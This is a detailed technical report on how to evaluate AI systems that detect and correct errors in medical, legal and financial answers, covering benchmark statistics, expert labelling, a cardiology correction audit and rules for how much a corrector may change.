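There may be too few natural errors to measure recall well. If 5% of claims are wrong, 1,000 claims contain about 50 errors, and a measured recall of 70% has a margin of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. The hospital can add a second set of errors that it inserts or deliberately looks for, especially rare and dangerous ones, as long as it reports results on that set separately. It shouldn't use the detector under test to find these extra errors, because the set would then leave out the errors the detector misses.

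### What experts miss on first reading

Expert labels are less reliable than they sound. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, divided into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers first marked the sections that contained errors, and GPT-5 then did the same. Finally, medical experts and fact-checkers separately reviewed the same 834 sections, nearly all of which had received conflicting judgements.

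A single first-pass annotator found only 21% of the sections that had errors according to the labels after expert review, while GPT-5 found 71%. The medical professionals among the first-pass annotators found fewer errors than the other groups.

The reviewing experts also revised their own judgements after seeing the comments from the annotators and GPT-5. When they first read each section without the comments, they saw an error in 65% of cases, wanted to do more research in 12% and saw no error in 22%. After reading the comments, they saw an error in 85%. They changed their minds about roughly a third of the sections they had first judged correct, though mostly to report minor errors. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing but wrong comment can sway an expert too, so some of these changes may be mistakes.

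The 21% probably makes the first-pass annotators look worse than they are, because reviewers sometimes counted missing information or bad citations as errors, and the first-pass instructions had largely left these out. GPT-5's score is also somewhat inflated, since its own flags helped decide which sections the experts reviewed. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, its typical recall against the same labels was 67%, still far above that of the first-pass annotators.

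The share of a detector's flags that count as correct can depend heavily on the choice of labels. Expert-reviewed labels confirmed 90% of GPT-5's flags, but only 2% would count as correct if the test used only sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed. A hospital that relied on a single reading could reject a useful detector because real errors it flagged were counted as false alarms.

Two experts can label each answer independently, with the source open, and then see each other's comments and a detector's flags before giving a final label. Keeping both the initial and final labels shows how much the comments and flags influenced the experts. The hospital could also include a few flags it knows to be false, to see how often the experts accept them. The experts will still disagree on some answers. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections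 they both reviewed, so a difference of two or three points between correctors may only reflect who did the labelling.

### Scoring the four abilities separately

MEDEC's original results clearly show how much a single accuracy figure can leave out, though the models date from 2024 and are now of historical interest. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published accuracies and the recall for each error type.

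| MEDEC test notes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Notes judged correctly | 70% | 67% |
| Faulty notes flagged | 63% | 95% |
| Faulty notes with the right sentence named | 54% | 83% |
| Correct notes flagged | 22% | 62% |

Claude and o1-preview had nearly equal accuracy, but if only 5% of a hospital's notes contained an error, about 13% of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with about 7% of o1-preview's.

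Error location needs its own score because a detector can flag a faulty note for the wrong reason. o1-preview did this with about 12% of the faulty notes. A corrector acting on those flags would rewrite a correct sentence and leave the error in place, yet the detection score counts each flag as a success.

Repair is harder to score automatically. MEDEC measures how closely a correction resembles a reference sentence, averaging three measures of similarity. One of the two doctors who took the test scored 0.45 and the other 0.71, partly because the first wrote longer corrections. In one case, the reference named Bruton agammaglobulinemia and several models wrote X-linked agammaglobulinemia, another name for the same disease. Similarity can also be too generous. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, give the example of a sentence that blames a patient's symptoms on hepatitis A when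 the reference says *Schistosoma mansoni*. Almost every word matches, but the correction is wrong. They propose this score instead:

score = α × (share of the reference's key terms present) + (1 − α) × (average text similarity)

where α sets how much the key terms count. This penalises the wrong organism, but a literal match on terms could still mark down a synonym. Experts should judge at least the repairs of serious errors themselves, as in the cardiology audit described in the next section.

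MEDEC measures preservation less well than detection or repair. Its repair score covers only notes for which both the reference and the system supply a correction, so rewriting a correct note doesn't lower the score. Systems also return only one sentence, so the test can't detect damage elsewhere in the note. The hospital should compare the whole answer before and after correction, and count the correct claims that were kept, removed or made false, as well as any false claims that were added. These counts, together with the detection and repair scores, are the inputs to the net-change formula.

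### Testing with pairs of notes

Zhang and Beheshti suggest a further check that suits inserted errors well. They separately show the model two versions of a note that differ in one sentence, one faulty and one correct. The model passes only if it flags the faulty version and clears the correct one. A model that flags everything passes no pairs, even if its F1 is respectable.

Fifteen open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters were tested on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. On average, 13 of them passed fewer pairs than the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each note. On the exam-based part of MEDEC, the three models with the highest F1 passed the fewest pairs, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

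Comparing these results with 25% is a little misleading, however. A coin gets both notes right in 25% of pairs, but it also gets both wrong in 25%. For any model,

both right − both wrong = share of faulty notes flagged − share of correct notes flagged

GPT-5 mini, which the team ran on the MEDEC notes for comparison, judged both versions correctly in 42.3% of pairs. Its balanced accuracy of 0.69 implies that this share is about 38 percentage points higher than the share it got both wrong, which is therefore only about 4%. It gave the same verdict on both versions in the remaining pairs, which make up more than half. It can therefore tell faulty notes from correct ones to a useful degree, but often its threshold is misplaced or it lacks the necessary knowledge. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of faulty notes and 93% of correct ones, so it can barely tell them apart. Reporting all four outcomes shows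 this difference between the models.

In the MEDEC pairs where a model wrongly flagged the correct note as well as the faulty one, it had still cited the erroneous sentence in the faulty note about 70% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a random choice. A buyer should therefore not take a detector's quoting the right sentence as proof that its verdict is sound.

### Why a rubric can miss a dangerous error

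Many medical benchmarks now score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader model checks one by one. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores drop when an answer becomes wrong. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert a single error from one of 13 types, and scored both versions against the same rubric.

On all three medical benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the rubric scores of an answer and its altered version. In one example, introducing a hundredfold overdose left the score unchanged. The AUROC, computed by comparing each answer with its own altered version and counting ties as half, was 0.599 on HealthBench, where rubrics did best.

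Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their judgements, the error was serious enough to change diagnosis or management. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which were among the errors that rubrics caught least often.

A rubric can catch a changed fact when one of its criteria names that fact. But it can't list every number that might be wrong, and a vague criterion such as "the answer is accurate" leaves the grader to rely on its own knowledge. A corrector could therefore change metformin's eGFR limit from 30 to 45 without losing a point. Rubrics are a reasonable way to check that an answer includes required advice, but a poor way to check that correction has introduced no errors.

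Checking claims against search results caught many of the errors that the rubrics missed. In 380 pairs with tied scores, the check selected the inserted error as a claim to verify in 88.7% of cases, and found no support for it in 87.5% of those. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified those answers, so some of the flags may be right. Without expert labels, the hospital would also have difficulty telling correct flags from false ones.

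### How the 2026 systems compare with doctors

Two doctors worked through 569 of MEDEC's 925 test notes without seeing the answers. The table compares their results with those of the best 2024 model for detection and those of MedGuards.

| MEDEC | Notes judged correctly | Error located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
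| MedGuards with Doubao-1.5 (2026) | 77.0% | 71.6% |

MedGuards needs no extra training. Two copies of a language model separately judge whether the note contains an error. If they disagree, a third copy decides, using their reasoning and confidence. The same process locates the error, and another copy rewrites the sentence. With the Chinese model Doubao-1.5, MedGuards detected errors better than one of the two doctors and located them better than both. This is a clear advance on the 2024 models, but the doctors saw only some of the notes, and two doctors are too few to represent the profession.

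Part of the gain in locating errors comes from the answer format. MedGuards writes out the suspect sentence, and software matches it to the closest one in the note. When the model had to give the sentence's number instead, accuracy with Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 61% to 36%. Writing out the sentence is a sensible design, but two systems are comparable only if they use the same answer format.

The MedGuards paper says that its system consistently improves performance in all three languages of MedErrBench, but its table includes some losses. For example, location accuracy with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Chinese notes fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. The baseline for DeepSeek-V3 is a bigger problem, as the next table shows.

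| Location accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 | English | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, in the MedErrBench paper | 58.2% | 50.5% | 64.0% |
| Alone, in the MedGuards paper | 31.8% | 30.9% | 39.0% |
| With MedGuards | 41.4% | 37.1% | 42.0% |

In all three languages, plain DeepSeek-V3 in one paper located errors better than DeepSeek-V3 with the full MedGuards system in the other, even though the two teams share several members. Different prompts or answer formats may explain this. The papers agree on the baselines for three other models, so the discrepancy is specific to DeepSeek-V3. MedGuards did improve DeepSeek-V3's error detection over both papers' baselines, to 80.8% in English and 81.5% in Chinese.

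These systems use models well behind the best available in late 2026, so the scores are better seen as a lower bound on what is now possible.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

A test is a poor measure of how a corrector will handle new cases if the corrector was trained on the test's questions. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) provides an unusually open example of this problem. Kishore attached a small trained module to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The module adjusts the model's word probabilities during generation, so the method isn't strictly post-hoc, but the same problem applies to any trained corrector.

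In the main result, the module corrects 53.3% of the model's errors on a 60-question exam, but all 60 questions appear word for word in the training data. A second exam rewords them, mostly by adding a phrase such as "Can you answer:", so its questions are nearly identical to the originals (median similarity 0.972 out of 1). The score on this version is 43.3%. Kishore states that neither exam tests wider generalisation.

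The 53.3% is the share of all answers that were right after correction (32 of 60), not the share of wrong answers that the module repaired. Without the module, the model had 7 right and 53 wrong. The module therefore repaired between 25 of the 53 (47%), if all 7 right answers stayed right, and 32 of the 53 (60%), if it made all 7 wrong. The published totals aren't enough to determine the repair rate or how many right answers the module made wrong on the exam.

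Leakage can also happen without the developer's knowledge. On MEDEC, o1-preview classified 73% of the exam-based notes correctly but only 58% of the private hospital notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on similar public text. That may be right, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the hospital notes (75%) than on the exam-based ones (67.5%), so the two sets also differ in other ways.

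Answers that rest on the same guideline or the same patient's record should all go into the same set, either training or test. Rewording questions or splitting them at random is not enough to keep the two sets independent. To show that a corrector works in a new specialty, the developers must leave that specialty out of both training and tuning.

Two public tests may also not be independent. The English part of MedErrBench and most of MEDEC both come from the MedQA exam questions, so doing well on both is weaker evidence of transfer than doing well on two unrelated tests. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) adds that MEDEC may reflect record-keeping in a single region. Testing on a hospital's own recent, unpublished answers is the best protection against both problems.

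### Repeating runs and reporting each group

Small changes in the set-up can matter more than the choice of model. Zhang and Beheshti ran every model with two prompts and two ways of choosing words. On the English part of MedErrBench, Llama 3.1-70B passed between 9.0% and 45.2% of pairs depending on the combination. By contrast, when Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine times with one prompt, its recall against the expert-reviewed labels stayed between 66% and 69%. The hospital should run the test several times with the exact prompt it will use and report the range. It should also try a few reasonable rewordings, because a corrector that works with only one wording may fail after a routine update.

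The hospital should also report results separately for each specialty, document type and language. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese notes, whereas 50% and 64%, respectively, contained errors. UltraMedical 70B, a medical model, passed 43.7% of the English MedErrBench pairs but only 16.8% of the Chinese ones. An average across languages would mislead a hospital about how a model performs in its own language. Pooling can also inflate a score, as it did on RAGTruth.

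### How many clean edits are enough?

The last question is how large the test must be to show that harmful edits are rare. Suppose experts check n independent edits and find none that is harmful. If the true rate of harmful edits is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the experts find no harmful edits among 300, the upper bound on the rate of harmful edits is 3/300, or 1%. A corrector that makes 10,000 edits a month could therefore still make almost 100 harmful ones. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 edits with no harmful ones among them. If the experts find one harmful edit among 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

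These figures also assume that the experts notice every harmful edit. If they notice only half, finding no harm in 300 edits limits the rate of noticed harm to 1% and the true rate to 2%. Given how much first readers missed in Cecil and Freedman's study, a second reading of apparently harmless edits may be more useful than a larger sample. If the 300 edits come equally from six specialties, each has only 50, which raises the bound for any one specialty to 6%.

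Edits to claims from the same answer aren't independent, because the claims share a patient, a question and often a source. One mistake can therefore make several edits wrong. If the corrector retrieves an old metformin label, it may wrongly change both the eGFR limit and the advice about starting the drug. If it retrieves the right label, both edits will probably be fine, and experts who have checked one will learn little more from checking the other.

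Suppose the 300 clean edits come from 60 answers with five edits each. A common approximation for the effective number of independent edits is

300 / (1 + (5 − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how strongly the outcomes within an answer go together, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 edits are worth about 100 and the bound is 3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 60 and the bound is 5%.

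For measures such as recall, Cecil and Freedman deal with this by resampling whole answers to estimate the uncertainty. That method fails when there are no harmful edits, because every resample of clean answers is also clean. ρ can't be estimated from the number of clean edits either, so the cautious choice is to set n to the number of answers. To support a harmful-edit rate below 1%, the hospital could check one randomly chosen edit from each of 300 answers, spread over different patients, drugs and source documents.

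## A claim-by-claim audit of correction in cardiology

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, applied a general design for evidence-based correction to cardiology and examined by hand every claim that the corrector flagged in its first round. They measured how often the verifier was wrong and how its mistakes affected the answers, whereas most evaluations of such systems treat the verifier's verdicts as true.

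### The questions and the corrector

The 160 questions concern four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). Half are about the 2025 guideline on heart valve disease, and the rest cover atrial fibrillation (2024), diseases of the heart muscle (2023) and prevention (2021). A hundred questions describe a patient, using details from published case reports, and 60 ask for a fact such as a treatment threshold. One of the three authors, a practising internist, approved every question. The team also turned the guidelines into 627 records and checked every table and figure against the original by hand.

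The corrector has five stages.

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into atomic claims. It sets aside statements about the individual patient, which no guideline can confirm.
3. A search finds the five guideline passages most similar to each remaining claim.
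4. GPT-4.1-mini uses only those passages to label the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims and keep everything else. The new answer goes back through the checks, with at most three rounds of correction.

The model answered from memory by design, because this produces natural errors to study. A commercial product would more likely show the model the guideline first, so the initial answers would contain fewer errors.

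The team compared four retrieval settings. The first kept each guideline table as one passage, and the second split tables into single recommendations or rows. The third and fourth also split the tables, but the third searched only the right guideline and the fourth searched only the right section of it. Running each setting three times on the 160 questions produced 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four settings started from the same first answer to each question.

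### What the flagged claims turned out to be

The verifier refuted 606 claims in the first round. The audit sorted them into four classes.

| Class | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Other source: correct by an outside source, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
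| Edition mismatch: follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Counting every verifier flag as an error would give 606 errors instead of 284, or 2.1 times as many. The 606 flags come from 160 distinct claims, because the same claim can appear in several runs and settings. Only 59 of those claims were true hallucinations, so the verifier's count of distinct errors would be 2.7 times the true number. Of the claims flagged under all four retrieval settings, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one.

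Most of the 59 errors were close to what the guideline says. Twenty-five were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold, and 14 misstated the strength or direction of a recommendation. Only six were citations to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the cited information.

Whether the fourth class counts as errors depends on what the corrector is for. For example, the 2025 valve guideline lowered the age cut-off for replacing a narrowed aortic valve through a catheter from 75 to 70, according to the *ESC Congress Update on ESC/EACTS 2025 Valvular Heart Disease Guidelines* (2025). A model may still give 75, the figure from the earlier edition. A doctor who wants current advice would probably call that an error, and Masimov and colleagues count three edition mismatches as genuine errors in the final answers. If all 37 count as errors, the share of useful flags rises from 47% to 53%.

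Better retrieval helped only a little. Precision was 44.7% with whole tables and 50.6% when the search covered only the right section, a difference that could easily be chance. Restricting the search this way also required knowing which section each question came from, which a doctor's question won't always make clear. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gives another reason not to expect much from retrieval alone. In its tests of a fact-checker on claims whose evidence was easy to find, 56 of 62 errors occurred even though the checker had all the evidence. However, many of those errors were failures to reach a verdict, whereas the cardiology verifier often reached a wrong one.

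### How correction turns a right claim into a wrong one

Depending on the retrieval setting, the correction loop ended with the verifier accepting the answer in 85% to 95% of cases, and 96% to 99% of final answers contained no refuted claim. Because the verifier can accept a wrong answer, the audit also traced what happened to each distinct claim.

| Outcome | True hallucinations | Verifier errors | Other source | Edition mismatch |
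|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Made wrong by correction | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still refuted at the end | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed results | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

The corrector fixed 38 of the 59 true hallucinations (64%), close to the 67% that annotators found for FactCorrector on everyday questions. But the verifier also wrongly refuted 75 correct claims, and the corrector turned 15 of them into errors.

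The metformin example shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer correctly states that patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take the drug. The search returns a passage that advises against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45. The verifier misses the word "starting", treats the different number as a contradiction and refutes the claim. The reviser then changes 30 to 45 to resolve the supposed contradiction. In the next round, the verifier checks the new claim against the same passage, finds a matching number and accepts the error.

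A claim that rests on another source more often becomes vague. Suppose the library doesn't mention contrast dye, and the verifier labels the advice to stop metformin before certain scans as refuted instead of unverifiable. The reviser has no better fact to substitute, so it may weaken the advice to "some patients may need to adjust their medicines before a scan". No passage contradicts that sentence, but the patient loses a usable instruction, as with a deleted claim. Eleven of the 18 claims in this class were weakened.

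After correction, the final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. Of these, 27 were actually correct and 49 were errors. The errors included 26 original hallucinations that the corrector had failed to fix and 17 errors (35% of the 49) that correction had introduced.

### A second verifier and a single expert

The team had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 refuted claims again, and 300 that the first verifier had marked as supported. The two models gave the same verdict on 74.2% of these claims. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.505, usually described as moderate.

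GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations but only 113 of the 235 verifier errors. If the corrector rewrote a claim only when both models refuted it, precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but 50 of the 284 hallucinations would remain. This rule would also prevent some damage, because GPT-5.4 would not have flagged 45.5% of the claims that correction harmed. The rule seems worthwhile where a wrong edit is worse than a missed error. However, GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, and models tend to accept their own mistakes.

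The internist reviewed every claim that the audit had provisionally labelled a true hallucination, and moved three of the 62 distinct claims to another class. The study describes no similar expert check of the claims labelled as verifier errors, so expert review could lower the measured precision but not raise it. If the 113 claims that both models refuted but the audit judged correct were all actually errors, precision would be 66%. The true figure is probably nearer 47%, since two models can misread the same passage in the same way, but a second expert should check the 113 claims before that figure is accepted.

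A second expert might well disagree with the first. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, three human experts checked facts from cancer research summaries, and the kappa among them was only 0.43. Five language models doing the same task had a kappa of 0.40.

### Errors the verifier missed

In a single run, the verifier flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors, depending on the retrieval setting. Combining three runs raised this to 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times where recall matters, since the extra runs cost only a few cents per question.

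The 59 errors include only those the verifier flagged at least once, so these recall figures leave out any it missed every time. Each run also seems to have started with a newly written answer. Some of the errors a run "missed" may never have appeared in its answer, which would make single-run recall look too low. A hospital that checks one finished answer three times may therefore gain less than the combined figure suggests. It would also get more false alarms than from a single check, and the study doesn't report precision for the combined runs.

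To look for errors that the verifier had accepted, the internist reviewed 100 claims marked as supported, without seeing any model's verdict. Eleven were claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, and three of those were wrong. Of the other 89, chosen at random, two were wrong. Disputed claims made up 11 of the 300 in the original sample, so the estimated error rate among accepted claims is

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 3.2%

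with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Again the mistakes were small shifts, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. None was an invention. The higher error rate among disputed claims suggests that a hospital with little expert time should spend it on claims about which two verifiers disagree.

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so an error rate of 3.2% implies about 452 accepted errors, or nearly one for every four answers. The interval runs from 95 to 963 errors. The review did not cover claims marked as unverifiable, which the corrector also leaves in the answer.

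### How much did correction help?

Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error that the verifier still refuted. Masimov and colleagues conclude that correction reduced hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 claims that were true hallucinations with 32 answers. The table uses the same unit for both sides of the comparison.

| Comparison | Before | After | Reduction |
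|---|---|---|---|
| Published: claims before, answers after | 284 | 32 | 89% |
| Known errors, counted as claims | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| Known errors plus estimated accepted errors | 736 | 501 | 32% |

The second row still shows a large benefit, a nearly sixfold reduction in the errors the verifier could detect. The study doesn't report how many first answers contained an error. If the 284 errors were grouped like the final 49, which fell in 32 answers, they would have affected about 185 answers. The share of answers with a known error would then have dropped from about 10% to 1.7%.

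The third row adds the 452 accepted errors to the counts before and after correction, assuming correction left them alone. The reduction ranges from 19% to 62% across the interval for accepted errors. This range may still overstate the reduction, because the count of 49 leaves out any bad rewrite that the verifier later accepted. The team mentions 44 flagged claims that correction harmed, but includes only 17 errors introduced by correction in the final count and doesn't explain the difference.

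The net-change formula gives a rough check that doesn't rely on the verifier's final verdict. The first answers contained an estimated 736 errors among 14,880 claims (e = 4.9%). The verifier flagged 284 of the 736 errors (d = 0.39) and 235 of the 14,144 other claims (f = 0.017). The outcomes for distinct claims give r = 0.64 (38/59) and h = 0.20 (15/75). By this estimate, correction repaired about 183 errors and created about 47, raising the share of correct claims by 0.9 percentage points.

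This corrector therefore helped at an error rate where the one in the example at the start of this report did harm, mainly because it flagged under 2% of correct claims rather than 10%. Its break-even error rate is about 1.3%, so the gain could still disappear if the first draft had fewer errors. It would also disappear if one new error mattered about four times as much as one repair.

The pipeline cost less than two cents per answer to run, so cost is unlikely to determine whether it gets used. But the study did not compare it with giving GPT-5.4 the guideline before it answers, which might have prevented many of the errors. The verifier was also a small model, well behind the best available in late 2026. The exact rates were measured on these models and four cardiology guidelines, and the team warns against extending them to other specialties without new tests.

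### The earlier study in oncology

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for cancer care. In the main experiments, GPT-4o performed every step. It received guideline passages before writing the first answer, then checked each claim against seven newly retrieved passages and the question itself. The team tuned the prompts on 50 questions about prostate cancer and tested them on three other sets, one of which contained real cases from a tumour board, where specialists meet to plan patients' treatment.

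| | Prostate cancer (tuning) | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Recall | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Precision | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

This work's human evaluators checked every verdict and recorded which answers got worse, so Masimov and colleagues are wrong to say that it audited only a sample of claims and didn't measure harm from correction. The evaluators also found that correction made 17% of the wrongly flagged claims false in the tumour board cases, close to the 20% in cardiology, and none in the other three sets.

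Recall fell from 78% on the tuning questions to about half on all three new sets, including the one on similar cancer questions, and moving to neurology did not lower it further. Some of the 78% therefore probably came from tuning, although each figure is based on few errors. Vladika and colleagues nevertheless take the neurology results as evidence that they had not overfitted the prompts to cancer questions. The benefit varied much more than recall did. The tumour board cases gained most, perhaps because no guideline passage answered them directly and the first answers left more to correct.

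Precision was much higher in oncology than in cardiology, but the two studies are hard to compare. The cardiology verifier was a smaller model, and its audit counted claims from other sources and editions against it. The 100% precision in oncology is based on very few flags, since 88% of the answers in that set had no claim marked false.

The team also compared its fact-checking corrector with Self-Refine, which uses no outside evidence, on a separate set of guideline questions. With GPT-4o, Self-Refine raised the score by 2.9 points and the corrector raised it by 1.1. With Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, Self-Refine raised it by 0.8 and the corrector by 4.4. Looking up evidence seems to help most when the model knows little. But these are rubric scores, and Farrow and colleagues showed that such scores often don't reflect a wrong dose or threshold.

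Finally, Vladika and colleagues ran the same procedure on the prostate cancer questions with six open models. MedGemma 27B improved 30% of its answers and made 6% worse, while Qwen 3 32B improved 18% and made 16% worse. OpenBioLLM 70B, a model with medical training, improved only 4% and made 10% worse, even though 88% of its flags were right, the highest share of any model, and it made none of the wrongly flagged claims false. Much of the damage therefore probably arose when the model rewrote the whole answer around the corrected claims. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the verifier, not the quality of rewriting, limits this kind of corrector. That fits their results with GPT-5.4 as the reviser, but rewriting may be the bigger problem for a hospital that runs a weaker model on its own computers.

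## Deciding what a corrector may do in medicine, law and finance

The cardiology corrector rewrote claims without human approval when its verifier refuted them. A hospital could use the verdicts more cautiously, for instance by showing them to a doctor and leaving the text unchanged. How much a corrector is allowed to do should depend on how it performs in local tests and how much harm its mistakes would cause.

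### Five actions, from flagging to silent rewriting

The table lists the actions a corrector could take if it classifies the eGFR limit in the metformin reply as wrong. The first action leaves the reader the most control.

| Action | Evidence to require first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the claim | Recall and precision on natural errors | Readers trust whatever has no flag |
| Delete the claim | Expert count of correct claims lost | A warning disappears and nobody notices |
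| Withhold the answer | Share of withheld answers that were right, and the wait for a human reply | Delay, or a user who turns to a worse source |
| Propose a rewrite | Repair rate, and how often readers accept bad proposals | A plausible wrong correction |
| Rewrite silently | A low upper bound on severe harmful edits in each specialty | A new error that looks like ordinary text |

A wrong flag mostly wastes time, because the original text stays in place. A flag should come with the relevant source passage rather than an argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a source document, in some cases with retrieved passages or a language model's explanation as well. The explanation made them rely more on the AI and miss more of its errors, while the passages made them rely on it less, sometimes too little.

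A corrector's deletions are hard to review. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can check a false statement against the record, but nothing in a document shows what is missing from it. The corrector can solve much of this problem by leaving a visible note, for example that it removed a statement about contrast dye. Withholding the whole answer removes more text, but the user knows that it has happened. Withholding makes sense when a professional can answer soon and a partial answer would be dangerous.

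A proposed rewrite shows the old text, the new text and the reason for the change, but the reason may be false. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, asked language models whether a cited page supported a legal statement. For about two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation quoted or described text that wasn't on the page. Software should copy the supporting passage from the source, so that the reader doesn't depend on the model's account.

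Silent rewriting needs the strongest evidence because the reader can't compare the corrected text with the original. Even 300 edits with no harmful changes only support a harm rate below 1%. Silent rewriting is easiest to justify where software can confirm the new text exactly, such as a figure copied from a company's accounts. Even then, the corrector should log every change.

Flagging a possible error is gentler than withholding the answer, but it isn't always safer. For example, a patient can't judge a flag on a kidney-function (eGFR) limit, so a chatbot for patients may do better to withhold the answer and refer the patient to a pharmacist.

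### Weighing errors by severity

Suppose a corrector repairs 40 minor errors in a test and adds 3 severe ones. Counting errors equally gives a gain of 37. If a minor error has a weight of 1 and a severe one a weight of 20, the result is

40 × 1 − 3 × 20 = −20

so the corrector does more harm than good. The sign changes when a severe error counts for 40/3, or about 13, minor ones. If the hospital's doctors all choose weights below 10, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If their weights run from 5 to 30, it does, and the hospital should choose a gentler action until they settle it.

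The number of severe errors is also uncertain. Observing 3 in a test is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 in tests of the same size. At a weight of 10, the estimated gain is 10, but the plausible range is from a gain of 34 to a loss of 48. A larger test focused on severe errors may therefore help more than debating the weights.

The weights should come from people who deal with the consequences of errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by its potential to harm the patient if nobody corrected it. These ratings rank the errors but can't be used directly as weights, because an error rated 5 may be hundreds of times as bad as one rated 1. To get weights, the hospital could ask each doctor separately how many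 misspelt drug names they would tolerate to avoid one wrong eGFR limit, then repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest answers.

An error also does less harm if the next reader is likely to notice it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false detail, but the least experienced one left it in. Severe errors that are hard to spot, such as a slightly wrong threshold, should get the highest weights.

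### Checking legal citations

Checking a case citation means establishing whether the case exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether it is still good law. A lookup can settle only the first, and only if the index is complete. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic citation check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. The check couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one missing from its sources, or judge whether a real work supported the claim.

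Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found the same weakness in law. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appellate briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case decided. AI agents then checked a test portion using web search and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

That portion contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A corrector that deletes every citation it can't find would remove genuine authorities, especially obscure ones. It should instead flag those citations and search for them in a fuller database.

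GPT-5 caught 84% of all inserted and model-written errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 caught 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were faulty, so precision would be lower on a careful firm's briefs, which would contain fewer faulty citations.

GPT-5's recall was 95% for altered quotations, 83% for misrepresented content and 53% for wrong page numbers. Wrong page numbers were thus the hardest error for it to detect, although Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest. Page numbers were difficult to check partly because a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The 83% may also overstate how well GPT-5 detects misrepresented content, because 258 of the 300 model-written statements were wrong, and an agent that tended to flag everything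 would do well on them.

Verma gave each model the cited page, so access to the source was not a problem. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, some changed to a different case and others only to a different page of the same case. Across 14 model configurations, recall was 93% to 100% when the substituted case came from an unrelated document. When only the page was wrong, recall was 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

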